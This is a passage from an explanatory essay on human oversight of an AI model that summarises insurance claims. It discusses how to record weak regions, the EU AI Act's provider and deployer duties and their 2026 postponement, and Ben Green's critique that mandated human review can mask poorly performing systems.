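A handler who discovers that the model misreads refunds can correct the summary in front of her. To protect other customers, she has to escalate the problem to someone with the authority to change how the insurer uses the model. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, correcting single outputs and changing the system belong to different layers of oversight, often with different staff.

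A useful record of a weak region would include:

- a description precise enough for two handlers to sort the same claims into it
- the error rate, the number of claims behind it, and the version of the model
- any sign that works there, with its hit rate and false-alarm rate
- the action to take, such as reading every original
- the person who can withdraw these claims from the model, and the date of the next test

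The record should also state when to escalate. For example, the insurer might stop using the model for handwritten claims if an audit finds that more than 20% of their summaries are wrong. Agreeing on the figure beforehand makes it harder for a manager with a backlog to dismiss it. Urgent warnings should reach someone while there is still time to act. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half, although Services Australia also has a cyber security centre that works around the clock.

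The insurer can record only what it knows, and other companies hold much of the information about a model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues examined this problem with a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model is legally responsible for the tool, but may be unable to get the technical details it needs to show that the tool complies. The employer who buys the tool then struggles to oversee it. An insurer can rely less on those details by testing the model on its own insurance claims, but it can't find out from outside whether a developer already knows of a weakness.

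### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who put a high-risk system on the market, and deployers, who use it. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and, where appropriate, how the system performs on specific groups of people. For example, a provider that knows its system often misreads handwriting should say so in the instructions.

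Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

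Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

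None of these three articles applies yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. The new dates depend on the type of system, and iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* gives them in a summary of the political agreement.

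| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as a tool for recruitment or credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

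Many systems fall outside the high-risk rules. In insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a model that summarises claims for roof repairs is probably not high-risk. If so, most of these practices would be voluntary for an insurer that uses such a model to read its customers' letters.

### Whether required oversight makes bad systems acceptable

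Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which research suggests most people do poorly. Requiring oversight may therefore fail to prevent mistakes. It can also reassure the public about a system that an agency should not have adopted, and shift the blame for the system's mistakes to the employees who were supposed to catch them.

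The insurer's figures show how this could happen. Suppose handlers used to write the summaries themselves and got 200 in 10,000 wrong. The board would reject a model that gets 300 wrong, but approves it after hearing that a person will check every suspicious summary. With a hit rate of 40%, the checks stop 72 errors and 228 get through, so the promise of oversight has left customers worse off than before.

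One reply is that Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, so it was never meant to make up for a bad system. This answers the objection only if regulators enforce those requirements. An agency could still point to its human reviewers when somebody questions the system's accuracy.

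Another reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. Once the insurer has adopted the model, the handlers protect 72 customers whose claims would otherwise go wrong. Green's objection concerns the earlier decision to adopt the model, so both points can be correct. Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A handler with 40 hours to check 1,150 claims is in that position, because the checks take 115 hours at six minutes each.

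Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. The insurer could get such evidence fairly easily before using its system. It could give its handlers a few hundred old claims with known errors, measure how many errors remain after their checks, and compare the result with the old method. Articles 14 and 26 require competent overseers with suitable tools, but they don't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors those overseers catch. Green's objection therefore still applies to the Act, since a deployer could appoint a trained person with full authority to stop the system and never learn that she misses most of its errors.
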